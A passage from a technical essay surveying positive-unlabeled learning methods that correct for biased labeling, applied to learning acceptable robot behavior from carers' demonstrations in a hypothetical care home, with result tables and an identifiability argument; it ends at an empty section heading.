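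They tested SAR-EM on eight data sets, each with two or four artificial yes-or-no features added that set each positive's chance of being labeled between 0.2 and 0.8. SAR-EM ranked significantly above two SCAR methods and the naive method of treating unlabeled examples as negatives. The naive method sometimes beat the SCAR methods. A SCAR method is designed to accept the right share of examples, and when it accepts them from the wrong region, it produces false positives as well as false negatives. A classifier that accepts C to make up for the missing B would make this mistake.

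These conditions are favorable because the algorithm was given a list of the features that had determined the labels, which engineers don't get with a set of demonstrations.

### Doing without a list of selection features

Later methods let the propensity score depend on all the features and replace the missing list with some other assumption.

Gerych and colleagues offer two assumptions, either of which makes it possible to estimate e(x). The first is that the features determine the class with certainty, as the pixels of a photograph determine whether it shows a dog. Every positive example then has a class probability of 1, so its e(x) is the rate at which examples like it are labeled. The second allows uncertainty about the class but requires e(x) to equal a constant k times the probability that x is positive. The labeling rate is then k times the square of that probability. If some examples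 are certain to be positive, k is the highest labeling rate in the data. Dividing an example's labeling rate by k and taking the square root then gives its probability of being positive, and multiplying that probability by k gives e(x).

Both methods did well where their assumptions held. On a collection of photographs with randomly assigned propensity scores, the certainty method estimated the scores with an average error of 0.13, compared with 0.20 for SAR-EM. On census data in which the researchers had made the classes overlap and tied the scores to the class probabilities, the square-root method led to a classifier with a 25% error rate. The certainty method, whose assumption did not hold there, led to a 75% error rate, much worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

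Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, assume a shape for each function instead. In their method, JERM, the class probability and the propensity score are both logistic, an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the features. The product of the two then determines both functions, but not which is which. In the care home, the correction is supposed to establish whether all B deliveries are acceptable and the supervisor marks one in twenty, or only one in twenty is acceptable and the supervisor marks every acceptable one, but the product is the same in both cases.

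To break the tie, JERM finds the nearest unlabeled neighbor of each labeled example and treats these neighbors, called spies, as positive. It adds every unlabeled example that currently looks at least as likely to be positive as the least likely spy, fits the propensity score to this enlarged set, refits the classifier, and repeats. If the demonstrations contain almost no B, almost no spies will be B either, because each spy is the nearest neighbor of a demonstration.

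Rejchel and colleagues compared JERM with other methods on 20 data sets. When the labels followed the assumed logistic form and 30% of positives were labeled, JERM was clearly more accurate than SAR-EM on 18 of the sets and about as accurate on the other two. On 16 sets, it was about as accurate as LBE, an older method that assumes the same form.

*Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (Kumar and Lambert, 2023) also uses strata, but finds them with an algorithm. The algorithm clusters the labeled positives by the features that best separate them from the unlabeled data, estimates the largest share of the unlabeled data that each cluster could account for, and adds the shares. In the care home with narrow chair arms, the A demonstrations could account for 30% of the rollouts and the B demonstrations for another 30%. These add up to the true α of 0.6, whereas a single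 estimate gave 0.316. But the method assumes that every rollout resembling a demonstration is acceptable, so it would also return 0.6 for the wobbly tables.

### Normalized weights and a neural network

The version of *PUe* that Wang, Chen and colleagues posted in 2026 adapts the correction to neural networks. It assumes α is known and divides each weight 1/ê by the sum of the weights, so that the weights add up to 1. If every propensity score is too low by the same factor, the error cancels. In one test on handwritten digits, normalizing the weights raised accuracy from 91.0% to 92.5%.

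The propensity scores come from a network that learns to tell labeled from unlabeled examples. A flexible network could memorize which examples are labeled, giving those scores near 1 and the rest scores near 0, which would make all the weights equal and remove the correction. PUe therefore adds a penalty when the sum of the scores over all the data differs from the number of labeled examples.

In this design, a network trained to tell labeled from unlabeled examples estimates the labeling rate, which equals the propensity score only for examples certain to be positive. For C in the supervisor's recordings, it would estimate 0.25 instead of 0.50. With a perfect network, reweighting the 270 marked clips would reproduce the mix of all 1,000 deliveries, good and bad, so the classifier would not learn to favor A or B over C.

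The next table shows what several methods would conclude from the supervisor's recordings with unlimited data, assuming that the clusters match the three behaviors.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability of being acceptable | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| SCAR, c = 0.3 | 1.67 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Strata by distance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Certainty, Gerych and colleagues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
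| Square root, Gerych and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Clusters, Kumar and Lambert | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PUe with a perfect network, α = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Most of the methods that correctly classify B as acceptable also classify C as acceptable, because they attribute both low labeling rates to selection. Only stratification distinguishes B from C, and it does so because whoever defined the strata knew what the supervisor was looking for.

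Real networks are imperfect, and PUe did help in experiments with biased labels. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize the vehicles in CIFAR-10 (airplanes, cars, ships and trucks) as positives, and varied how evenly the labels covered the four classes. Accuracy is in percent.

| Shares of the labels | Without correction | PUe without the penalty | PUe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 91.8 |
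| 10, 10, 30, 50 | 90.8 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| 72, 15, 10, 3 | 84.5 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| 8, 86, 2, 4 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 88.2 |

The largest gain was 2.5 points. The gain was smaller in the last row, which Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute to some kinds of vehicle having too few labels. A set of demonstrations with one B has the same problem. The same method improved accuracy by 0.8 points on brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where nobody knows the true propensity scores, but that gain is about the size of the variation between runs.

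### The cost of correcting when nothing is wrong

An unnecessary correction can reduce performance, which matters to an engineer who can't tell whether the demonstrations are biased. In the first row of the table above, where SCAR holds, the correction lowered PUe's score by a tenth of a point. The drop can be much larger, as with the nine-point loss on CIFAR-10 in the comparison by Teisseyre and colleagues.

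JERM also lost its advantage under SCAR. With 70% of positives labeled, it was clearly worse than the square-root method on eight of the 20 data sets and clearly better on one. It still did better than the naive method on 13 sets and worse on two.

The independent benchmark by Wang, Wu and colleagues gives every positive the same chance of being labeled, so there is no bias for PUe to correct. They compared PUe with the ordinary PU risk, choosing each method's settings without any true negatives. PUe was 2.4 points less accurate on one CIFAR-10 task and 2.4 points more accurate on another. On two tasks with larger photographs, it was 3.6 points less accurate on one and 4.2 points more accurate on the other. An unneeded correction seems mainly to make accuracy less predictable, rather than consistently lower.

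### What the selection features of a demonstration could be

All of these experiments use tables of measurements, texts or images, so none of them tests the proposal to apply the correction to demonstrations. Rejchel and colleagues note that estimating propensity scores is natural when the labels fall within a single sample, while most work on two separate samples assumes SCAR.

The obvious candidates for selection features are the circumstances of recording.

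| Feature | Can a log record it? | Does a rollout have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes, with an identifier | No |
| Interface, such as a joystick or hand guiding | Yes | No |
| Time pressure | Partly, through deadlines or the number of waiting tasks | Only if engineers simulate it |
| Rule for discarding recordings | Yes, if engineers keep the rule and the rejected recordings | Yes, if the rule depends only on behavior |

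The last column matters because the methods compare labeled and unlabeled examples that share the same selection features. A rollout has no operator, so an engineer can't place it in an operator's stratum. One solution is to learn what is acceptable from people's recordings alone. The engineer would keep every attempt, including the rejected ones, and treat the chosen recordings as labeled and the others as unlabeled. They would then train a classifier on these recordings with the propensity-weighted risk. The classifier would use only features of the behavior and its surroundings, so it could score rollouts too. The propensity scores would also stay the same when the policy changed, unlike scores that relate demonstrations to the current rollouts.

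Logs can correct only the selection stages they cover. In the earlier example that left B at a twentieth of A's rate, the controls and an engineer's discards each halved the number of B recordings. Complete logs of spoiled and discarded recordings would justify a weight of 4 on each remaining B recording. That would restore B to a fifth of A's rate but leave the staff's own preference uncorrected.

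Recording who the operator was wouldn't correct the bias either. Stratifying by operator assumes that each person's demonstrations are a random sample of what is acceptable, and a carer who always hands over the cup violates that assumption. The carer's preference is between A and B themselves, so the propensity score has to depend on the same feature that acceptability might depend on. The list of selection features therefore no longer helps.

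The alternative is to set the propensity scores in advance. Bekker and Davis observe that these scores are known when the selection mechanism is known, for instance when a hospital tests patients according to a protocol. Engineers could keep a random tenth of the recordings their discard rule rejects and give each one a weight of 10. To handle habit, the care home could have carers draw a card before some deliveries that names a method at random, and let them refuse it if the resident would mind. The cards would name A and B equally often, and a refusal would show that the carer had considered the method and rejected it.

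## Using order or confidence instead of a selection model

To weight demonstrations by their propensity scores, an engineer needs the scores or, with SAR-EM, a list of the features that influenced selection. Other methods require less information. Some assume only that experts are more likely to demonstrate behavior that is more clearly acceptable. Another relies on people reporting how sure they are that each demonstrated behavior is acceptable.

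Below, p(x) is the probability that an example with features x is positive, and g(x) is the probability that it is labeled, so g(x) = e(x)p(x).

### When doubtful positives get fewer labels

Doctors are more likely to miss a disease that causes few symptoms. He, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Instance-Dependent PU Learning by Bayesian Optimal Relabeling*, built a method on this pattern. They measure how clear a case is by its probabilistic gap,

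Δ(x) = Pr(y = 1 | x) − Pr(y = 0 | x) = 2p(x) − 1,

which is 1 for a certain positive, 0 for an even chance and −1 for a certain negative. As Bekker and Davis formalize it, the probabilistic-gap assumption is

e(x) = φ(Δ(x)), where φ is an increasing function.

The chance of a label therefore rises with the gap and depends on nothing else.

Under this assumption, g ranks examples in the same order as p. Suppose p(x₁) > p(x₂). Then x₁ has the larger gap, so e(x₁) > e(x₂) ≥ 0, and

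g(x₁) = e(x₁)p(x₁) > e(x₁)p(x₂) ≥ e(x₂)p(x₂) = g(x₂).

If p(x₁) = p(x₂), the gaps are equal, so the propensity scores are equal and g(x₁) = g(x₂). An ordinary classifier trained to tell labeled from unlabeled examples therefore ranks them correctly, although its scores are too low to be probabilities of being positive.

He and colleagues use this to relabel part of the data. Since g can't exceed p, an example with g above 0.5 is more likely positive than negative, and the method relabels it positive. To relabel negatives, it needs the value of g where p is 0.5. If positives at that boundary have a propensity score of 0.2, g is 0.1 there, and an example with g below 0.1 is probably negative. The method estimates this cutoff from the lowest scores among the labeled examples, or by trying several cutoffs on held-out data. It drops the examples between the two cutoffs and reweights the rest to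 compensate.

In simulations, He and colleagues compared their method with Elkan and Noto's, which assumes SCAR. In six settings with separate classes, where labels went missing more often near the boundary, their method was 1.5 to 4.0 percentage points more accurate. But when the classes overlapped and each positive had the same 30% chance of losing its label, Elkan and Noto's method reached 96.1% accuracy and theirs 89.4%, no better than treating every unlabeled example as negative. Their method can also estimate the cutoff badly. In one setting on Splice, a real data set, using the lowest labeled score as the cutoff gave only 48.7% accuracy, while trying several cutoffs gave 59.2% and treating the unlabeled examples as negative gave 56.9%.

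### Assuming only that the order survives

The proof uses the probabilistic-gap assumption only to show that g and p have the same order, so a method could assume that directly. Kato, Teshima and Honda, in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, do so. Their invariance-of-order assumption is that, for every pair of examples,

p(x₁) ≥ p(x₂) if and only if g(x₁) ≥ g(x₂).

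This assumption is weaker than the probabilistic-gap assumption, because e(x) may fall as p(x) rises, provided their product still rises. For example, experts might label 60% of the positives among examples with an even chance of being positive, but only 40% of examples certain to be positive. The values of g are then 0.30 and 0.40, in the same order as p. SCAR also satisfies this assumption, since multiplying p by a constant leaves its order unchanged.

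With two separate samples, the ratio of their densities gives the ranking:

f_labeled(x)/f(x) = e(x)p(x)/(αc).

Neither α nor c depends on x, so the ratio ranks examples in the same order as g and, by assumption, as p. The ratio doesn't give the probabilities themselves, so Kato and colleagues describe the classifier as only partially identified. An engineer who knows α can get yes-or-no answers by accepting the top-ranked fraction α of the unlabeled examples.

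This works in the care home with narrow chair arms. The density ratio is 3.17 for handing over the cup (A), 0.17 for setting it on the table (B) and zero for setting it on the chair arm (C). With α at 0.6, the engineer accepts the top 60% of rollouts, which are exactly A and B. The ranking wrongly puts A above B, but this doesn't affect the classifier because both rank above C. Given enough data, every acceptable behavior that experts sometimes show will rank above every unacceptable one, provided that the features determine whether a behavior is acceptable and experts never demonstrate anything unacceptable.

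In the supervisor's original recordings, C was acceptable half the time and the order was A, C, B. With α at 0.9, the engineer would accept every A, every C and an arbitrary three quarters of the B deliveries. That gives an error of 20%, twice that of accepting only A and B. Even with the narrow chair arms, the density ratio would be a poor reward, because it would give A 19 times the reward of B.

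The experimental evidence for the method is mixed. Kato and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier PU methods on various real data sets. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) compares methods on three sets of small images, with biased labels created by Kato and colleagues' procedure. The researchers trained a network on the true classes, then drew the labeled examples from the positives the network was most confident about. The bias therefore suited Kato and colleagues' method, but the method made more errors on all three sets than the non-negative PU risk, which ignores bias. On handwritten digits, its error rate was 15.9%, compared with 8.8% for the non-negative PU risk.

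Kumagai and colleagues found the opposite when they measured only the ranking. They made some kinds of positives more likely to be labeled than others, and the order method ranked examples better than the non-negative PU method on all six of their main data sets. The two comparisons differed in several ways, including the size of the unlabeled sets and the share of positives, so they don't show whether the cutoff caused the errors on the images.

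### Threshold calibration

In *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025) argue that existing methods either must estimate a propensity score for every example or restrict the labeling process too much. They instead make a new assumption, which they show is more general than several common ones, and combine it with results from robust statistics. They report more accurate predictions and shorter run times than the best existing methods.

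A more general assumption is more likely to hold, but a method still needs one. Kumagai and colleagues class this method with those that restrict the form of the selection probability, and warn that such methods deteriorate drastically when their assumptions fail. No method could tell the care home's sound tables from wobbly ones using only the demonstrations and rollouts.

### The left-handed grasp

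An expert who avoids borderline behavior could satisfy the order assumptions. For example, a surgeon might show students recordings of textbook operations and leave out those where the outcome was in doubt. Bekker and colleagues also mention that labeled examples may be the more obviously positive ones.

The assumptions fail for differences in style. Suppose a robot with two arms picks up mugs, and a right-handed engineer marks some of the acceptable grasps as demonstrations. Holding a mug by the handle is always acceptable, but holding it by the rim is acceptable 60% of the time because the robot sometimes spills the contents. Which hand the robot uses doesn't affect whether a grasp is acceptable, but the engineer mostly marks grasps that look natural to a right-handed person.

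| Grasp | Chance of being acceptable, p(x) | Propensity score, e(x) | Chance of being marked, g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right hand, handle | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Right hand, rim | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Left hand, handle | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Left hand, rim | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |

The engineer does avoid doubtful grasps, marking acceptable handle grasps twice as often as acceptable rim grasps for both hands. But g ranks the right-handed rim grasp above the left-handed handle grasp. If the four kinds of grasp were equally common and the engineer kept only the top half as ranked by g, the classifier would accept every right-handed grasp, including the spills, and reject every left-handed one.

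Two behaviors that differ only in style have the same p(x), so both order assumptions require them to have the same g(x), and therefore the same e(x). Among behaviors that are certain to be acceptable, the order assumptions are thus identical to SCAR. They allow experts to neglect doubtful behavior, but not to prefer one safe style over another.

Bekker and Davis give examples of the same problem outside robotics. A search advertisement's position on the page affects whether people click on it, and a patient's socioeconomic status affects whether they see a doctor. In both cases, whether an example gets a label depends partly on something other than how clearly positive it is.

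Neglecting whole types of positives when labeling can raise error much more than neglecting doubtful ones. In *Arbitrary Positive Shift*, one task was to separate odd digits from even ones. The non-negative PU method had an error rate of 5.5% when the labeled digits were a fair sample of the odd ones, but 35.1% when they were all 7s and 9s. In the separate test where the labels favored the clearest positives, its error rate was 8.8%. Labeling only 7s and 9s is an extreme case, since the other odd digits had no chance of a label, but a set of demonstrations with no left-handed grasps is extreme in the same way.

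*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* proposes methods that reduced the 35.1% error to between 7.1% and 9.4%. They use a second unlabeled sample, whose positives have the same bias as the labeled ones, to learn what negatives look like. For the robot, that sample could be unsorted recordings of the engineer's attempts. But the methods assume that negatives look the same in both samples, so the policy would have to fail in the same ways as the engineer.

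An engineer who knows that the choice of hand is irrelevant can make the order assumption hold by ranking left-handed and right-handed grasps separately. The handle then ranks above the rim for each hand, and keeping the top half of each list gives the right answer. But the engineer must recognize the style in advance and set a cutoff for each group.

Another option is to find out which alternatives the person had a chance to choose. *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data* (Kato, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates a user's exposure to an item from the user's response to it, since a positive label requires both. For the mugs, a log would record which grasps the engineer had looked at. If the engineer reviewed only clips from a camera on the robot's right side, the log would show why left-handed grasps are rare, but it couldn't correct for the engineer's taste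 among those clips.

### How confidence scores correct the bias

The data determine only the product of e(x) and p(x). Kumagai and colleagues get p(x) for each labeled example from outside the data, as a confidence score r(x), the probability that an example with those features is positive. They train a classifier to estimate g(x), and divide:

e(x) = Pr(s = 1 | x)/Pr(y = 1 | x) = g(x)/r(x).

Each labeled example then gets a weight of 1/e(x), or r(x)/g(x). For the mugs, the weight is 2.5 for a right-handed handle grasp, 5 for a right-handed rim grasp and 25 for a left-handed handle grasp. After weighting, the demonstrations contain the four grasps in the same proportions as all acceptable grasps, and the method doesn't need a model of the engineer's preferences.

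The method aims for a good ranking, which it measures by the AUC, the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. An advantage of this measure is that training doesn't require α. Let R be the probability that a random negative outranks a random positive, and q the probability that a random member of the whole population does. That member is another positive with probability α, in which case each is equally likely to rank higher, so

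q = α/2 + (1 − α)R.

When α is fixed, the ranking that minimizes q also minimizes R, so training can compare the weighted positives with the whole population without identifying any negatives.

When demonstrations and rollouts are separate samples, an ordinary discriminator can estimate the other factor in the weight. The optimal discriminator D satisfies (1 − D)/D = f(x)/f_labeled(x), so a demonstration's weight is r(x)(1 − D)/D, up to a constant factor. In the care home with narrow chair arms, this weight is 0.32 for A and 6 for B. Since there are 19 times as many demonstrations of A as of B, the two behaviors have equal total weight.

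### Why the scores need not be exact

People are often overconfident or underconfident, so their scores may not be true probabilities. Kumagai and colleagues prove that the best ranking stays the same if r(x) = h(p(x)) for any strictly increasing function h. The reason is visible in the weights:

1. A behavior's frequency among the labeled examples is proportional to g(x)f(x). Multiplying by the weight r(x)/g(x) cancels g(x) and leaves r(x)f(x).
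2. For any two behaviors x and x′, ranking x′ above x incurs a penalty proportional to r(x)f(x)f(x′). Ranking x above x′ incurs one proportional to r(x′)f(x)f(x′).
3. The lower penalty comes from putting the behavior with the higher confidence score on top. If h is increasing, that is also the behavior more likely to be acceptable.

For example, a cautious reviewer might score every handle grasp at 0.7 instead of 1 and every rim grasp at 0.2 instead of 0.6. The estimated propensity scores would be wrong, but the handle would still rank above the rim for both hands.

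By the same argument, any preference for a style in the confidence scores goes directly into the ranking, because with unlimited data the method ranks demonstrated behaviors by those scores. If reviewers find left-handed grasps odd and score the handle grasp at 0.5 and the right-handed rim grasp at 0.6, the ranking will again favor the rim. This error isn't an increasing distortion, because the two grasps have the same p(x) but different scores.

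The next table gives average AUC, in percent, from Kumagai and colleagues' experiments. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were labeled. The last two columns show results for a similar ranking method that assumes SCAR and for the order method of Kato, Teshima and Honda.

| Data set | With confidence scores | All scores set to 1 | Assuming SCAR | Order method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
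| Handwritten digits | 89.8 | 87.7 | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| Clothing | 95.0 | 93.7 | 94.1 | 94.7 |
| House numbers | 66.7 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.4 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 84.4 |
| Diabetes | 73.4 | 69.3 | 71.7 | 72.3 |
| Blood | 55.1 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 54.5 |

Confidence scores helped, but they never improved on assuming SCAR by more than 1.7 points. On all six data sets, setting every score to 1 was worse than making no correction. This is probably because a doubtful example with few labels then looks like a certain positive that was overlooked, so it gets too much weight.

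Kumagai and colleagues got the scores in these experiments from a classifier they had trained on 10,000 examples labeled with their true classes. An engineer with that many judgments of robot behavior would have little need for PU learning. The researchers also distorted the scores by raising them to various powers, and the method's performance stayed fairly stable, as expected from the proof.

They ran two further tests with confidence scores from human annotators. On photographs from CIFAR-10, the scores averaged close to 1, and using them gave an AUC of 59.9%, compared with 60.0% when every score was set to 1. On clothing, using the scores raised the AUC from 81.9% to 82.9%, but the method that assumes SCAR reached 83.2%.

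### Who could score demonstrations

PN-GAIL already uses human confidence scores to discount poor demonstrations, and the experts are the obvious people to ask for such scores. But experts have usually chosen recordings they consider acceptable, so most of their scores would be close to 1, as with the photographs.

The method requires the probability that a behavior with the same recorded features is acceptable, but carers might also score whether the particular attempt they watched was acceptable. A carer who watches a recording of a cup resting safely on a chair arm would give it a score of 1. The correct score in the supervisor's original recordings is 0.5, because half the deliveries with the same recorded features put the cup on an arm that is too narrow. To get that score, the care home would have to show carers only the recorded features and hide the outcome.

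A panel might do better. Kumagai and colleagues suggest averaging the labels that several annotators give to the same example, so the care home could ask ten residents to watch each clip and use the share who approve. Averaging would partly cancel out individual mistakes, but not a shared preference for familiar methods. The residents would have to judge whether setting the cup on the table is acceptable, rather than whether they are used to it.

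Kumagai and colleagues also mention language models and existing classifiers as sources of confidence. But if one of these is reliable on unfamiliar styles, engineers could use it to score the rollouts directly. Scoring only the demonstrations makes sense when judgments take a lot of time or money, or when the scores depend on information that exists only for the demonstrations, such as an expert's notes.

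Even perfect scores for the demonstrations would give almost no information about behavior missing from them. If the engineer never marked a left-handed grasp, such grasps would appear only in the unlabeled data, which the model is trained to rank below the demonstrations. Their total weight would be zero, the same as for grasps that always spill, so the best ranking would put the two on the same level, however many more right-handed grasps were scored.

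Styles that are very rarely marked have a similar problem. To keep training stable, Kumagai and colleagues raise any estimate of g(x) below 0.01 to 0.01. If the engineer marked only one in 500 left-handed handle grasps, each marked grasp would get a weight of 100 instead of 500, and the style would still count for only a fifth of what it should.

Reviewers might therefore make better use of their time by reviewing rollouts. In the care home with narrow chair arms, they would see B six times as often as in the demonstrations, and would also see C, which the robot needs to avoid.

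## Behavior no one demonstrates: what the data cannot settle and what reward to give

When 5% of the carers' demonstrations showed the cup being set on the table, an engineer could give those recordings more weight. Suppose the carers film a new set in which they always hand over the cup (A). The robot's rollouts are still 30% A, 30% setting the cup on the table (B) and 40% putting it on a chair arm too narrow to hold it (C). If B is acceptable, the positivity condition now fails, and the engineer has no recordings of B to reweight. But the robot keeps doing B, so the engineer has to choose a reward for it.

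### Two care homes with the same data

Carers in two hypothetical care homes hand residents their tea. In the first, they do this from habit, though the tables are steady and residents would be happy to find their tea there. In the second, the tables wobble, so leaving a cup on one is unacceptable. Each recording stops when the cup leaves the carer's hand, so it doesn't show whether the table wobbles.

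| | Steady tables | Wobbly tables |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | All A | All A |
| Rollouts | 30% A, 30% B, 40% C | 30% A, 30% B, 40% C |
| Is B acceptable? | Yes | No |
| Class prior, α | 0.6 | 0.3 |

No method that uses only the demonstrations and rollouts can tell these homes apart. The proof has four steps:

1. The demonstrations have the same distribution in both homes. How often B appears among them depends on the product of its propensity score and its probability of being acceptable. With steady tables the propensity score is zero, and with wobbly tables the probability is zero, so the product is zero either way.
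2. The rollouts also have the same distribution, because the same policy produces them and the recorded features omit the wobble.
3. Any particular collection of demonstrations and rollouts is therefore equally likely in both homes. A method's verdict on B depends only on that collection, and perhaps on some random numbers, so it accepts B with the same probability q in both.
4. The method is wrong about B with probability 1 − q if the tables are steady and q if they wobble. These add up to 1, so in at least one home it is wrong at least half the time.

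Since B makes up 30% of the rollouts, the expected error in one of the homes is at least 15%, however much data the engineer collects. A larger network or a different training objective can change q, but q will still be the same in both homes.

The proof requires the difference between the homes to be absent from the data. If the recordings ran ten seconds longer, some rollouts in the second home would show spilled tea. The method would still need information that a spill is unacceptable, and no demonstration contains a spill.

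*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* proves a similar limit for rules about average behavior, such as how often a robot may use the table. If every demonstrated policy obeys such rules, any mixture of those policies does too. For example, if one carer never uses the table and another uses it for half of all deliveries, a robot can safely use it for any share up to half. Any policy outside the range of mixtures would break some set of rules that every demonstrator could have obeyed while behaving optimally. A robot that must be guaranteed to be safe therefore has to stay within that range, which widens only if the demonstrators are diverse enough, for instance because they have different goals.

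### What could break the tie

Knowing α would help but might not be enough. If α is 0.3, the A rollouts account for all the acceptable behavior, so B must be unacceptable. If α is 0.6, another 30% of the rollouts must be acceptable, but they could be all of B or three quarters of C.

An engineer could instead assume that similar behaviors tend to have similar chances of being acceptable and of being demonstrated. Bekker and Davis argue that this smoothness assumption can partly replace the assumption that some examples are certainly positive. For B, the result would depend on how the engineer measures similarity. A cup on a table resembles a cup on a chair arm at least as much as it resembles a cup in someone's hand.

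Knowing why the carers never use the table could help too, as in the earlier examples of the training manual and the shelf above the radiator. The remaining options are to learn what failures look like or to ask someone about B.

### How many examples a rare behavior requires

Mansouri and Ben-David show that the number of demonstrations needed grows roughly as 1/r, where r is lower when some acceptable behavior is more underrepresented. If B makes up half of the acceptable rollouts, r is 0.1 when 5% of the demonstrations show B and 0.01 when 0.5% do, so the second case needs about ten times as many demonstrations. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound that holds for any number of unlabeled examples, so unlimited rollouts can't make up for too few demonstrations. When r is 0, no finite number of demonstrations is enough.

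The reason is that their learning rule selects, from the classifiers that accept every demonstration, the one that accepts the fewest rollouts. A single demonstration of B would force that classifier to accept B. Without one, it rejects B in both care homes, which is right only where the tables wobble.

The requirements are much stricter when demonstrations also include behavior that the policy never performs. With r at 0.5 and a million possible examples, Mansouri and Ben-David's bound implies that for any learner with 500 examples in total, there is a problem on which it has more than a 10% chance of an error rate of at least 10%. With a trillion possible examples, the same is true for any learner with 500,000 examples.

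Assuming a gap between the classes makes learning possible, but the bound on the number of rollouts grows steeply with the number of features. The method divides the feature space into small boxes and discards any demonstration whose box contains no rollout, and the bound grows with the number of boxes. For features scaled from 0 to 1 and a margin of 0.1, two features require about 200 boxes and ten require about 10¹⁵.

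Mansouri and Ben-David also give a bound for demonstrations from an arbitrary distribution. When α is known, the bound allows an extra error of at least 4α times a distance between the demonstrations and the acceptable behavior. That distance is twice the largest difference between their probabilities for any relevant group of behaviors. With steady tables, all of the demonstrations are A but only half of the acceptable rollouts are, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows an extra error of at least 2.4. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here. To keep the allowed extra error below 0.1, A's share of the demonstrations would have to be within about two percentage points of its share of the acceptable rollouts.

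### Learning from failures that stay the same

In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, Hammoudeh and Lowd show that a classifier can learn to accept behavior absent from the labeled examples. Besides the labeled positives, their methods need two unlabeled sets, one from the setting where the labels were collected and one from the setting where the classifier will be used. The methods assume that the negatives have the same distribution in both sets and that the class prior of each set is known.

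Suppose the care home also has the carers' unsorted recordings, of which 80% show A and 20% show C, because carers sometimes misjudge the chair arm. An engineer could use a two-step version of the method:

1. Find out what failures look like. Ordinary PU learning subtracts the acceptable 80%, which are all A, from the unsorted recordings. This leaves only C.
2. Subtract those failures from the rollouts. With α at 0.6, 40% of the rollouts are failures, so the engineer removes 40% of C. This leaves 30% A and 30% B, all of which the method considers acceptable.

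The method accepts B because carers never fail that way, which amounts to assuming that anything new is good. With wobbly tables, the calculation would wrongly accept B if the engineer still used 0.6 for α. Using the true value of 0.3 would expose the error, because the engineer would have to remove 70% C from rollouts that contain only 40%. But an engineer who estimated α from the largest share of rollouts that C could explain would get 0.6 in both homes.

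The methods did well in experiments where the assumption held. In one, the labeled positives were photographs of cats and dogs, the negatives were deer and horses, and the new positives were airplanes and cars. The methods' error rates were 11.2% to 14.9%, compared with 47.5% for the non-negative PU method and 7.7% for a classifier trained on true labels from the new setting. When the labels were unbiased, the methods did worse than the non-negative PU method, with error rates of 10.0% to 11.6% on handwritten digits, compared with 5.5%.

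The distribution of failures probably changes as a policy learns. Early in training, a robot drops cups at random, which carers rarely do. Training then removes the failures that the reward penalizes, so the remaining failures are increasingly ones it does not penalize. If a robot learned to tip the cup into a resident's lap, the method would accept this for the same reason it accepts B, since no carer ever fails that way.

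Hammoudeh and Lowd note that learning is impossible without further data or assumptions when both classes can change arbitrarily. They tested a milder case by training on email from 2005 and testing on email from 2007. Both spam and legitimate mail had changed, with legitimate mail coming mostly from Enron in the first set and from a university server in the second. Their methods had error rates of 25.1% to 33.0%, compared with about 41% for the non-negative PU method and 0.6% for a classifier trained on true labels from 2007.

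A little information about the current policy's rollouts can replace the assumption that failures stay the same. In *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) allow both the positive and negative classes to change. They combine a lot of old data with a little from the new setting, and reweight the old data to resemble the new. The new data can be two unlabeled batches, as long as the engineer knows what share of each is positive and the shares differ.

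For example, suppose residents report only how many deliveries were unacceptable each day. In rooms where the chair is far from the door, the rollouts are 35% A, 35% B and 30% C, and residents complain about 30% of them. Where the chair is close, they are 15% A, 15% B and 70% C, and residents complain about 70%. If good deliveries have the same mix in both kinds of room, and bad ones do too, the distribution of good deliveries is

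(0.7 × first batch − 0.3 × second batch) / 0.4.

This gives 50% A, 50% B and no C. The complaints show that B is acceptable, although nobody demonstrated it or judged a particular delivery.

### Labeling some of the failures

An engineer could also label a few obvious failures. Hsieh, Niu and Sugiyama (2018), in *Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data*, study labeled negatives that represent only some kinds of negative. With ρ for the share of the population that belongs to those kinds, they write the risk as

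R(g) = α E₊[L⁺] + ρ E_known[L⁻] + (1 − α − ρ) E_rest[L⁻],

where E_known is an average over the labeled kinds of negative and E_rest is an average over all other negatives. To estimate the last term, they first train a classifier to recognize examples that resemble either the positives or the known negatives. Unlabeled examples that resemble neither then count as negatives.

This method assumes that the labeled positives represent all positives. If the engineer labeled C as a failure, B would resemble neither the demonstrations nor the known failures, so the method would tend to reject it. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method would accept B from similar evidence because it assumes instead that the known failures represent all failures.

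Labeled failures still help separate good behavior from bad behavior that looks like it. In an experiment with photographs, the positives were cats, deer, dogs and horses. The error rate was 21.1% without labeled negatives, 20.2% with some cars and trucks labeled as negatives, and 18.8% with some birds and frogs labeled instead. Hsieh and colleagues attribute the larger gain to birds and frogs looking more like the positives than vehicles do. By the same reasoning, labeling a cup balanced on the edge of a table as a failure would help more than labeling a cup on the floor.

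### Asking people about chosen rollouts

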